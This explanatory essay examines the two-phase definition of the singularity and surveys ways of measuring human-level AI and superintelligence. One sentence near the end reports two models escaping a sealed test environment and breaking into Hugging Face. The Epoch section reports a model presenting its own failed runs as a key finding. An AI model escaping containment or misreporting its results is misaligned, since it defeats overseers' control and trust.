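# Two-phase definitions of the singularity: human-level AI first, superintelligence second

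## What is the two-phase definition of the singularity?

The two-phase definition treats human-level AI as the first phase of the singularity and superintelligence as the second. The singularity is a supposed turning point at which machine intelligence changes human affairs beyond prediction or control. Some writers use the term for the arrival of AI as capable as a human, while others consider that a step on the way and reserve the term for AI far beyond any human. The two-phase definition is a compromise between these views. Lance Eliot, an AI scientist and fellow of CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, proposed it in one sentence of a paper about law, *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020). Few authors have discussed the two-phase wording as such, and no established school of thought defends it, but the disagreement it addresses is much older and better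 documented.

Human-level AI, which many authors call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though authors differ on which people and which tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains. Both terms describe levels of ability, whereas an intelligence explosion is a process in which machine intelligence rises rapidly because AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. A machine could in principle reach either level through ordinary engineering, without an explosion, so a person can consistently believe that AI will reach these levels and doubt that an explosion will occur.

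### The word before 2020

Histories of the word usually start with Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing a conversation about technology in general, and the sentence does not mention thinking machines. Eliot takes the sentiment to have been that computers might reach and perhaps eclipse human intelligence, which is more than the text supports. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, read the same sentence more cautiously and thought that von Neumann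 had "normal progress" in mind. The oldest use of the word therefore supports neither side of the later dispute.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought machine intelligence into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often drop this condition, as Eliot does and as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute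 (MIRI) does in its introductory *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*.

In 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since there is an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary intellectual abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

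Good never used the word singularity. According to Nikola Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012), Vinge applied the word to the idea in the magazine Omni in January 1983. Ten years later, in an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge attributed the coming change to the creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence". He suggested that computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up", people might merge so closely with their computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. On his account, human-level AI alone does not count as the singularity. He wrote that if people can create a machine equal to themselves, there is little doubt that they can construct more intelligent beings "shortly thereafter", but that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he foresaw only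 a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. Any compromise definition has to accommodate Vinge's view, because he is the clearest example of someone who requires superintelligence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" and tied it to the speed of technological change. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history. *Reinventing humanity* (2006), written for The Futurist magazine, calls the singularity "a future period" and includes in it genetics, nanotechnology and the merging of brains with computers. Kurzweil expected what he calls strong AI by about 2029 and machine intelligence that vastly exceeds biological intelligence by the mid-2040s. Because a period has no single moment of arrival, whether the singularity means human-level or superhuman AI matters somewhat less under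 this usage, though Kurzweil plainly expected both.

Danaylov's list of sixteen definitions shows how much usage varied by 2012. In one entry, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorts the definitions into three schools (accelerating change, an event horizon past which nobody can predict, and the intelligence explosion) and argues that many of them contradict one another. Danaylov prefers Vinge's definition but sometimes uses another, in which the singularity is whatever happens "right at or shortly after" the moment when people first create strong AI. This wording leaves open whether the singularity begins with human-level AI or with the superintelligence that follows.

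*The Singularity Controversy* (Amnon Eden, 2016), a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. The word "careful" excludes from the start any author who counts human-level AI alone as the singularity. In the account summarised by the philosopher Vincent Müller in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), AI reaches human level, human-level systems develop superintelligent ones, and the singularity is the sharp turn after that, when the development of AI slips out of human control. So when Eliot wrote, the best-known definitions placed the singularity somewhere beyond human-level AI, and anyone who applied the word to human-level AI alone was departing from common usage and needed to explain why.

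### Eliot's three readings

Eliot's own subject was the "legal singularity". The legal scholar Benjamin Alarie had introduced that idea in 2016 for a future in which abundant data and better methods of inference make legal uncertainty obsolete: once the facts of a case are settled, everyone can know what the law requires. Eliot thought that discussion of the legal singularity would gain from a closer look at the general one, and his paper opens with a review of it. He calls the general concept "relatively ill-defined" and separates three things that people mean by it:

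- (a) AI attains human intelligence.
- (b) AI eclipses human intelligence and attains superintelligence.
- (c) An intelligence explosion takes place, in which AI generates further intelligence.

The wording of (b) covers two thresholds. An AI slightly better than people at everything would have eclipsed human intelligence, but it would not "far surpass" the cleverest person, which Good's definition requires. Eliot does not assign this intermediate case to either side.

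He then reports several opinions about how the three are related. One is that AI may have to reach human level before it can go further. Others hold that an explosion could start from AI well below human level and carry it past that level almost instantly. Some expect superintelligence to arrive by a more "mundane" route, with no explosion or with one so gradual that the name hardly fits. And some believe that nothing lies beyond human intellectual capacity, which would make human-level AI the limit and mean that the singularity can only be (a).

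A more cautious version of that last opinion appears in a later paper, *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023), which describes the singularity as the point at which AI agents can design agents smarter than themselves, leading to exponential growth. The author doubts that there is enough "headroom" above human-level intelligence for such growth, or at least for more than a few degrees of it. This is weaker than saying that human intelligence is the ceiling, because it allows for machines somewhat better than people. Eliot names nobody who holds the stronger opinion.

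From the three readings, Eliot derives seven possible requirements for the singularity (any one reading, any two together, or all three) and adds "other". Earlier accounts fit this list fairly easily. Vinge requires (b) and expects (c) to come with it. The account in Müller runs through (a) and (b) to a rapid self-improvement that looks like (c). Order also matters, and the list doesn't show it. In Good's argument, an ultraintelligent machine comes first and sets off the explosion, whereas some of the people Eliot has in mind expect the explosion to come first and produce the superintelligence.

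### From human-level AI alone to two phases

Eliot begins with a simpler definition than the two-phase one. "For purposes of this discussion", he relaxes the requirements of superintelligence and of an explosion, and accepts (a) alone as sufficient.

Eliot reasons that people care about the singularity because of the good or harm it might bring to society. He sees "ample room" to suppose that human-level AI could bring good or harm on the scale that those who insist on superintelligence assume only superintelligence could, because people could copy it and share it all over the globe. A human expert can be in only one place, and training another takes decades. A program with the same abilities could run on any suitable computer, and the number of copies would make up for each copy being less capable than a superintelligence.

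This argument is about what "singularity" should mean. If the word refers to an upheaval, then anything able to cause that upheaval qualifies, and its level of intelligence is secondary. Whether many copies of a human-level system would have effects comparable to those of a superintelligence is a separate factual question. Eliot doesn't estimate how many copies there would be, what they would cost to run or what they could achieve together. The argument is therefore roughly as tentative as his own statement that there is room to "speculate".

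He then tentatively offers a compromise that would "split the difference" between the two sides. The singularity would have a phase one, reaching human intelligence, and then a phase two, which involves superintelligence. He does not say how long phase one might last or whether phase two has to follow. He does write of "a singularity at phase one", which suggests that the word already applies when human-level AI arrives. The intelligence explosion, reading (c), has no phase of its own. It could presumably carry AI from one phase to the next, but the definition does not depend on it.

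Eliot notes that some people are not satisfied with the division and insist that only superintelligence can be the singularity. He calls this "somewhat a disingenuous contention" if there is no means to specify what superintelligence consists of, and he believes there is none, since he finds "a paucity of substantive criteria" for it. He therefore asks how anyone would know whether a machine had attained superintelligence or was a human-level AI that merely seems superintelligent to humans. One common answer is "I'll know it when I see it". Eliot considers the people who give it "not especially contributory" to a serious discussion and does not pursue the question further.

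Eliot's passage makes several claims that can be judged separately. The first is that criteria for superintelligence are lacking. The second is that without criteria, people could not tell a superintelligence from an impressive human-level system. Third, by using the word "disingenuous", Eliot accuses the opponent of dishonesty, not just vagueness. The last claim is that recognizing superintelligence on sight cannot replace a stated criterion. A reader could accept that criteria are scarce and still think that Vinge, for example, was sincere in requiring superhumanity. Eliot cites no source for any of these claims in the passage and works through no example.

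He does not build on the two phases afterwards, either. After a paragraph on Kurzweil, he returns to his starting point and advises against being preoccupied with whether superintelligence or an explosion occurs. What matters to him is human-level intelligence that people can replicate and distribute. So he ultimately prefers (a) alone, and the two-phase definition is a concession to those who want more.

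### The same division in a scale for legal AI

Later in the paper, Eliot develops the division between human-level and superhuman AI further, using a seven-level scale for AI that performs legal reasoning. The scale resembles the one engineers use for self-driving cars, from which he borrows the idea of a system that works on its own within a limited domain. Level 0 is law on paper. Level 1 is office software, and Level 2 is more advanced aids, such as machine learning that predicts how cases will come out. From Level 3 upwards, he matches each level to a stage of the legal singularity.

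| Level | What the AI does | Status in 2020, according to Eliot | Stage of the legal singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reasons about law semi-autonomously | Mainly prototypes and research | Tryout |
| 4 | Works autonomously in a limited legal domain | None as yet | Stage A: single fields, such as family law |
| 5 | Works autonomously in every legal domain, within the bounds of human intelligence | None as yet | Stage B: all of law |
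| 6 | Exceeds human legal reasoning | Indeterminate | Stage C: all of law, with superhuman AI |

Level 5 corresponds to phase one and Level 6 to phase two, at least within law. He calls Level 5 "quite a tall order", but it can be described as extending a system that handles one field of law unaided to all of them. Level 6 is everything in Level 5 plus something "ill-defined" that is perhaps "as yet unknowable". He says nobody has a viable indication of what superhuman intelligence consists of or what kind of thinking it could do. He takes no position on whether superhuman AI is possible, and includes the level as a "placeholder for that which might never occur" so that the scale is complete. The status column lists Levels 4 and 5 as "none as yet", which implies that one would know what to look for, and Level 6 as "indeterminate".

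Stage C is harder to identify than Stage B. An observer can tell when an AI moves from Stage A to Stage B by checking how many fields of law it handles. Stage B already covers all of law, so Stage C differs only in that the AI is superhuman, and Eliot says nobody knows what that amounts to.

The legal singularity does have a finishing line of its own, and Eliot notices it. Alarie's version arrives when legal uncertainty is gone. Eliot welcomes this as a measuring stick, one that leaves people free to set aside how the result came about, and observes that it seems to need neither superintelligence nor an explosion. He later finds the stick too strict, since the smallest remaining trace of uncertainty would mean that the legal singularity had not arrived. Even so, it is a criterion of the kind he misses in talk of superintelligence. (Alarie himself, in a passage that Eliot quotes, treats the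 technological singularity as "akin" to superintelligence. On the general concept, then, the inventor of the legal one sides with the people whom Eliot thinks disingenuous.)

### What the compromise is for

Suppose one person says the singularity will come in 2030, meaning human-level AI, and another says 2045, meaning superintelligence. If the word refers to a single event, at least one of them is wrong. Under the two-phase definition both can be right, because the first has dated phase one and the second has dated phase two. They may even agree about everything that will happen. If they still disagree, it is about how soon AI will match people, how much longer it will take to far surpass them, or whether it ever will. Evidence is more useful for answering those questions than for deciding whose use of the word is correct.

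Eliot also treats seemingly rival definitions as stages in a sequence elsewhere in the paper. Some writers say that the legal singularity must cover the whole of the law, others that it can occur in one field at a time. He remarks that both views "might be in agreement" if the legal singularity evolves from the narrow form to the wide one. They conflict only if someone insists that nothing counts as a legal singularity until it covers every field. Eliot orders human-level AI and superintelligence in the same way, as successive phases of one singularity.

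A staged definition was not wholly new. Danaylov includes one from the futurist John Smart, who described a change after which technology develops autonomously, surpasses humans in mental complexity, or improves itself effectively instantaneously, "or if only one of these at first, soon after all of the above". Smart also allows the singularity to arrive in parts, but he does not include parity with humans, the part Eliot wanted to count.

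*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), published in the same year as Eliot's definition, distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which a mathematical measure of machine intelligence grows to infinity. These categories do not correspond to Eliot's phases. A machine that only equals human intelligence has reached phase one but not the weak singularity, and any superintelligence of finite ability belongs to phase two but has not reached the strong singularity.

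The motive for the strong definition is nonetheless close to Eliot's complaint. People cannot agree on how much intelligence should count as the singularity. If the model's value for intelligence goes to infinity, it passes every threshold anyone might propose, so the choice of threshold doesn't matter. But the strong definition may exclude too much. Kurzweil insisted that growth rates during the singularity would remain finite, however large, and that there would be no mathematical rupture. By the strong definition, the event he spent decades predicting would not be a singularity. Eliot's phase two requires far less than infinite intelligence, which is closer to what most people mean by the word, but someone still has to decide how much is enough.

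## What would count as reaching human level?

Eliot does not say whether human-level legal AI should match a typical lawyer or the best one, or a single lawyer or a large firm. Most definitions of human-level AI leave similar gaps, although the two-phase definition treats human-level AI as the part that people can specify. These gaps mattered little while every machine fell short by any standard. By late 2026 AI systems met some standards and missed others, so whether phase one has begun now depends on which standard is used.

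### Choices hidden in "human level"

Whether an AI has reached human level depends on which humans it is compared with. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, lists the median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in a field and the entire human population as candidates, and each gives a different threshold. For example, an AI that writes better than the median adult may still write worse than every working novelist.

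The choice of tasks matters as much. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires an AI to be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and admits that this leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but the full automation of labour did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. The surveys are too old to be much use as forecasts now, but the 69-year gap came largely from describing a similar achievement in two ways.

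Human level could also mean the level of one person or of many people working together. A hospital, for example, can do things that none of its staff could do alone. "AI" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean one system or several. If a company has one model that excels at proving theorems and another that excels at writing software, "AI can do both" is true even if no single model does both well.

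Finally, some authors judge a system by what it can do, and others by what it can learn. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. A model trained on thousands of worked examples may perform very well and still learn inefficiently. Aguilera Briones argues that the best-known recent definitions, including Chollet's, measure different quantities rather than estimating the same one with varying success.

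### The DeepMind levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses percentiles to specify which humans a system is compared with. It rates performance separately from generality, so a chess engine can be superhuman but narrow and a chatbot general but weak. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and one that does so on most cognitive tasks is "Competent AGI". Higher levels require higher percentiles, up to a superhuman level above everyone. Morris and colleagues placed the language models of the time at Emerging AGI. No public system had then reached Competent AGI, which they thought came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

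The median is more demanding than it sounds because it only counts people who have the skill in question. A system that translates from Japanese, for example, is compared with people who know Japanese. No single person is as good as the median translator, tax adviser and chemist, so a system that was Competent at most skilled tasks would have a much wider range of skills than any individual. Morris and colleagues give no fixed list of tasks, so two judges could agree on the percentile and still disagree about whether a model had passed on "most" tasks.

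### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on test results. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, gives each a weight of 10%, and adapts the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. A score of 100% means AGI.

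| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

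These totals are out of date, since several generations of models have followed GPT-5, but the way the score works still matters. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, where the test goes no further than calculus, so a later model that proves new theorems would not score any higher there. GPT-5 also scored zero on storing long-term memories, which covers everyday tasks such as recalling the plot of a film from last weekend. A model with only that defect would score 90%.

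The abilities are weighted equally to reward breadth. The weights affect how close a system appears to be to human level, but not whether it has reached it, because a score of 100% requires full marks on every ability. One could object that hearing and reasoning are not equally important, but this matters only for scores below 100%.

That requirement may be stricter than the definition. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of the Guardian Council in Iran, and plenty of well-educated adults would get at least one of them wrong. An AI that was weak in one area would fall short of AGI, even though a person with the same weakness could still be a well-educated adult. The test is lenient in other ways, since Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities and specialised job skills. They do not offer the score as a prediction of how much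 work AI will automate. They want to measure a single human-level mind, not "a superhuman aggregate" of everything educated people know.

### Uneven capability in late 2026

During the months when AI solved famous mathematical problems, it kept failing at the ordinary work of a small research organisation. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave models tasks that its staff do regularly and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The first round tested six models on eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

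*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still consider this a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, and the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer produced a simple chart. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment.

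The result was the same with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, so whether AI had reached human level at that task depended on whether it was compared with a contractor or an employee.

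The finding that no model passed any task may understate what the models can do. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once a model masters it, the count of mastered tasks will stay at zero however many tasks the models can do. Epoch's employees are also specialists, so its standard is closer to expert level than to the median adult.

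The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and web apps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare an AI's work with that of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, a rapid rise, though the rate is still low. Even a perfect score would not settle whether AI had reached human level, because such projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while most professions are not, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

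Strengths also differ between models. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He finds that the weak spots are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. They may also be harder to test for.

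### Claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both men lead companies that profit if people believe the claim. Aguilera Briones recommends recording such interests whenever someone proposes or applies a definition, without treating them as proof that the claim is false.

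Under some definitions, Huang is right, and AGI arrived even earlier than he said. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. On this view, AGI came years before Astra. But it did not perform at human level, so it can't be the first phase of a definition that starts with AI as capable as a human.

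Aguilera Briones examined the claim, close to Huang's, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported it, and these leave "human" unspecified, so a claimant can pick whichever group of people and set of tasks suit the claim. The DeepMind levels, the ten-ability score and Chollet's approach did not support the claim, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and nobody else had yet applied the method.

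The evidence in that exercise dates from 2024 and 2025, and one part of it is out of date. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which a system must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goals without instructions. It scored 99.9% when software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence of learning at human level in that kind of environment, though ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI. Because the two scores differ so much, the verdict can depend on whether one counts the supporting software as part of the AI.

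The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, answers Huang with a list. In December 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

- Four that they expect of ordinary adults: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventions, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
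- Two at expert level: write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four at the limit of human ability: write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins the bet if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, which both men agreed would be strong evidence of generality. A panel of judges will decide. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

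Only six of the tasks are at ordinary or expert level, so Brundage needs at least two of the exceptional ones to win the bet. Marcus describes the list as a test of AGI "as good or better than the best human". Yet *A Definition of AGI*, which he wrote with 32 others, sets the bar at a well-educated adult. One task on the list is to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, which few well-educated adults have done.

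In August 2026, Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, counted "no more than two" of the ten as done. Later results strengthen the case for three of them:

- **Video games.** Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 comes close to what the task requires, although those environments are purpose-built puzzles. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. That took six months of progress between models, not a few hours of learning by one.
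- **Checkable proofs.** OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The bet requires success on twenty papers from different areas of mathematics.
- **Nobel-calibre discovery.** The same solution is a candidate, if the judges accept mathematics as science and consider the result paradigm-shifting. A stronger internal model found it, not Astra, which weakens it as support for Huang's claim about Astra.

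If the judges accepted all three, and Marcus's two were different ones, the total would be five. The outcome would then depend on the other tasks. Most of these involve writing, and people may disagree about its quality long after they agree about what the machine produced.

### Giving up human level as the goal

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose abandoning the human standard rather than repairing it. They argue that human intelligence is not general, because evolution fitted people for the skills needed for survival, and that people overlook what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player in history, yet ordinary computer programs play far better, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans.

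Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have little of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because the first assumes unlimited resources.

They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that popular definitions fail. In their view, the definition in OpenAI's charter can't be assessed because the list of valuable work keeps growing, and the one from Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent because it calls a human range of abilities general. This last objection barely affects phase one, since someone who wants to know when AI matches a well-educated adult can drop the word "general" and keep the test. They answer that the word leads researchers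 to aim too low, but that objection is about what the field should build and doesn't affect whether anyone can measure human level.

They propose instead AI that can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also do things humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks, which is easier to measure than performance on an endless list of jobs. But "exceed humans" still doesn't specify which humans, and someone has to decide what is important. If this were the only goal, the two-phase definition would lose its human-level phase and keep only a target above human level.

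Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, also told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". It is probably arbitrary on a scale of possible intelligence, but less so in economic history, because it is the point at which a machine can take over a person's work.

### How far phase one shares the problem

Human-level AI has many conflicting criteria, which is a milder problem than Eliot's complaint that superintelligence has too few. Independent judges can check, at least roughly, whether a system meets each of the better criteria, and testers can give people the same tasks to see where human level lies. Testers cannot calibrate a standard far above every human this way. People still disagree about which criterion to use for phase one, and more test results will not settle that.

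The purpose of the definition can narrow the choice of measure. Eliot counted human-level AI as a singularity because people could copy a machine expert and spread it around the world. That argument requires a system that does expert work to a standard its users would accept, but the system need not remember films or write great novels. For his purpose, Epoch's tasks and the Remote Labor Index are more relevant than the ten-ability score or most of Marcus's list. By those two measures, phase one had not arrived as of the latest 2026 results, despite fast progress. Someone who cares about machines that think like people could reasonably choose other measures.

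AI's uneven capabilities also cause problems whichever criterion is chosen. By a lenient standard, phase one began years ago, with systems that few people would call a turning point in history. A strict standard would delay phase one until AI has overcome its last weakness. By then the same AI may be far beyond any human at mathematics and much else, so part of phase two could already be in place. Anyone who forecasts that phase one will come in 2030 therefore needs to name a standard, and a strict enough one may leave little or no time between the phases.

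## Does the lack of criteria refute those who require superintelligence?

Phase one has too many criteria, but Eliot says phase two has too few, and he holds this against people who accept only superintelligence as the singularity. Even if he is right about the criteria, his conclusion doesn't follow, because people can use a word sincerely and meaningfully before anyone has defined it precisely. The missing criteria do make it hard to confirm that superintelligence has arrived, but the two-phase definition has the same problem in its second phase.

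### The missing premise

Laid out in steps, the objection is:

1. Some people accept only superintelligence as the singularity.
2. Nobody can specify what superintelligence consists of.
3. Therefore their insistence is empty or, in Eliot's word, "disingenuous".

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. It needs two more assumptions, and Eliot argues for neither. Calling the insistence empty assumes that a requirement has no content if nobody can specify it. Calling it disingenuous assumes that the people who insist know they can't say what they are asking for and pretend otherwise.

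Whether a demand is empty doesn't depend on whether the person making it is sincere. It would be fair to suspect someone of bad faith if, whenever a machine did what they had asked for, they announced that real superintelligence was something else. But the evidence would be their conduct over time, not the lack of a definition.

The objection is aimed at views like those in two 2026 responses to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 25 July Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Marcus answered that the singularity usually means "a step beyond AGI", at which machines have all the abilities of human experts and a great many others besides. He took this from Good's 1965 paper. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, relied on Vinge instead and required machine intelligence both to exceed human intelligence and to improve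 itself repeatedly. "Exceed" is a lower bar than Good's "far surpass", but self-improvement is an extra condition.

Neither reply looks like bad faith, since both definitions are decades older than Altman's remark. Marcus even shares Eliot's grievance. He complains that the executives who announce the singularity never define it, and says that, as far as he knows, only he has asked them to. In his bet with Brundage, he also agreed to a test of ten tasks that could prove him wrong about AGI.

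To deny that superintelligence has arrived, Marcus needs only a condition that every superintelligence would have to meet, not a full criterion. Anything a step beyond AGI must be able to do what AGI can do, and by his count current AI could do at most two of the ten tasks. Riemer and Peter make the same kind of argument from self-improvement. Shortly before Altman's remark, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter point out that the models learned nothing from the break-in, because a model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs. They accept that models help to improve parts of AI systems, but they count this as engineering that humans initiate.

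Conditions of this kind can only justify the answer "not yet". The lack of criteria will matter if a system passes all ten of Marcus's tasks, because he will then need another way to decide whether it is a step beyond AGI.

### No definition, no test, no threshold

Eliot treats three complaints as one, although they have different consequences: nobody can say what superintelligence is, nobody could find out whether a machine has it, and nobody has agreed how much ability is enough.

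A missing definition would be the most serious gap, since people might not know what they were demanding. But Good did offer a definition, and people can often manage without one. In 1966 the philosopher P. T. Geach accused Plato's Socrates of assuming that you can't know a word applies to something unless you can give a general criterion for it. Geach called this a fallacy, because people know many things they can't define, and a set of examples may be more useful than a definition. *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (Wolfsdorf, 2020) argues that Plato did intend Socrates to hold this view, at least about virtue, which supports Geach's reading of Socrates but not the view itself.

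Geach added a warning that helps Eliot. If people agree neither on a criterion nor on any examples, they can't tell whether they mean the same thing, and their discussion is futile. Nobody can point to an actual superintelligence, but people can describe one. A machine that did better research in every science than all living scientists combined, and was as far ahead in every other intellectual activity, would satisfy Marcus and presumably Eliot. A pocket calculator would satisfy neither, so they agree on enough examples to start a discussion.

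A missing test is a different problem, because a question can have an answer that nobody can find. Either an even or an odd number of people were awake in London at midnight on 1 January 1700, though no one will know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates "relative" borderline cases, where the question has a definite answer but the means of finding it fall short, from "absolute" ones, where the speaker's own habits of language leave the answer open. If superintelligence lacks only a test, it could still arrive, though people may be unable to recognise it.

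A missing threshold makes a word vague, like "heap", but a vague word can still apply to things. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one more grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. This seems to imply that a million grains are not a heap either, but heaps exist, so the reasoning must be flawed. The same reasoning would imply that no machine can ever be superintelligent, because a machine that barely beats the best human is not superintelligent, and one more point on a test never makes the difference.

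Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the sorites argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains. Some think that "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. Others, called supervaluationists, consider every acceptable way of making the word precise. A statement true on all of them is "super-true", and one true on only some is neither true nor false. On either view, a million grains make a heap. Likewise, the chatbots of 2023 fell short of superintelligence wherever one reasonably draws the line. Without a threshold, we can't name the exact day superintelligence arrives, but we can still classify the clear cases.

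### Temperature before thermometers

People talked about hot and cold long before they could measure either. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how measurement developed. People first relied on their own sensations, then built thermoscopes, which use the expansion of a fluid to show which of two things is hotter but give no number. Numerical thermometers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, and for more than a century nobody agreed on these. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the book, lists early proposals such as a candle flame, melting butter, the greatest summer heat and the hottest water that a motionless hand can endure. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each instrument maker kept his own standards. This lack of agreed standards did not make people disingenuous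 when they called fire hotter than snow.

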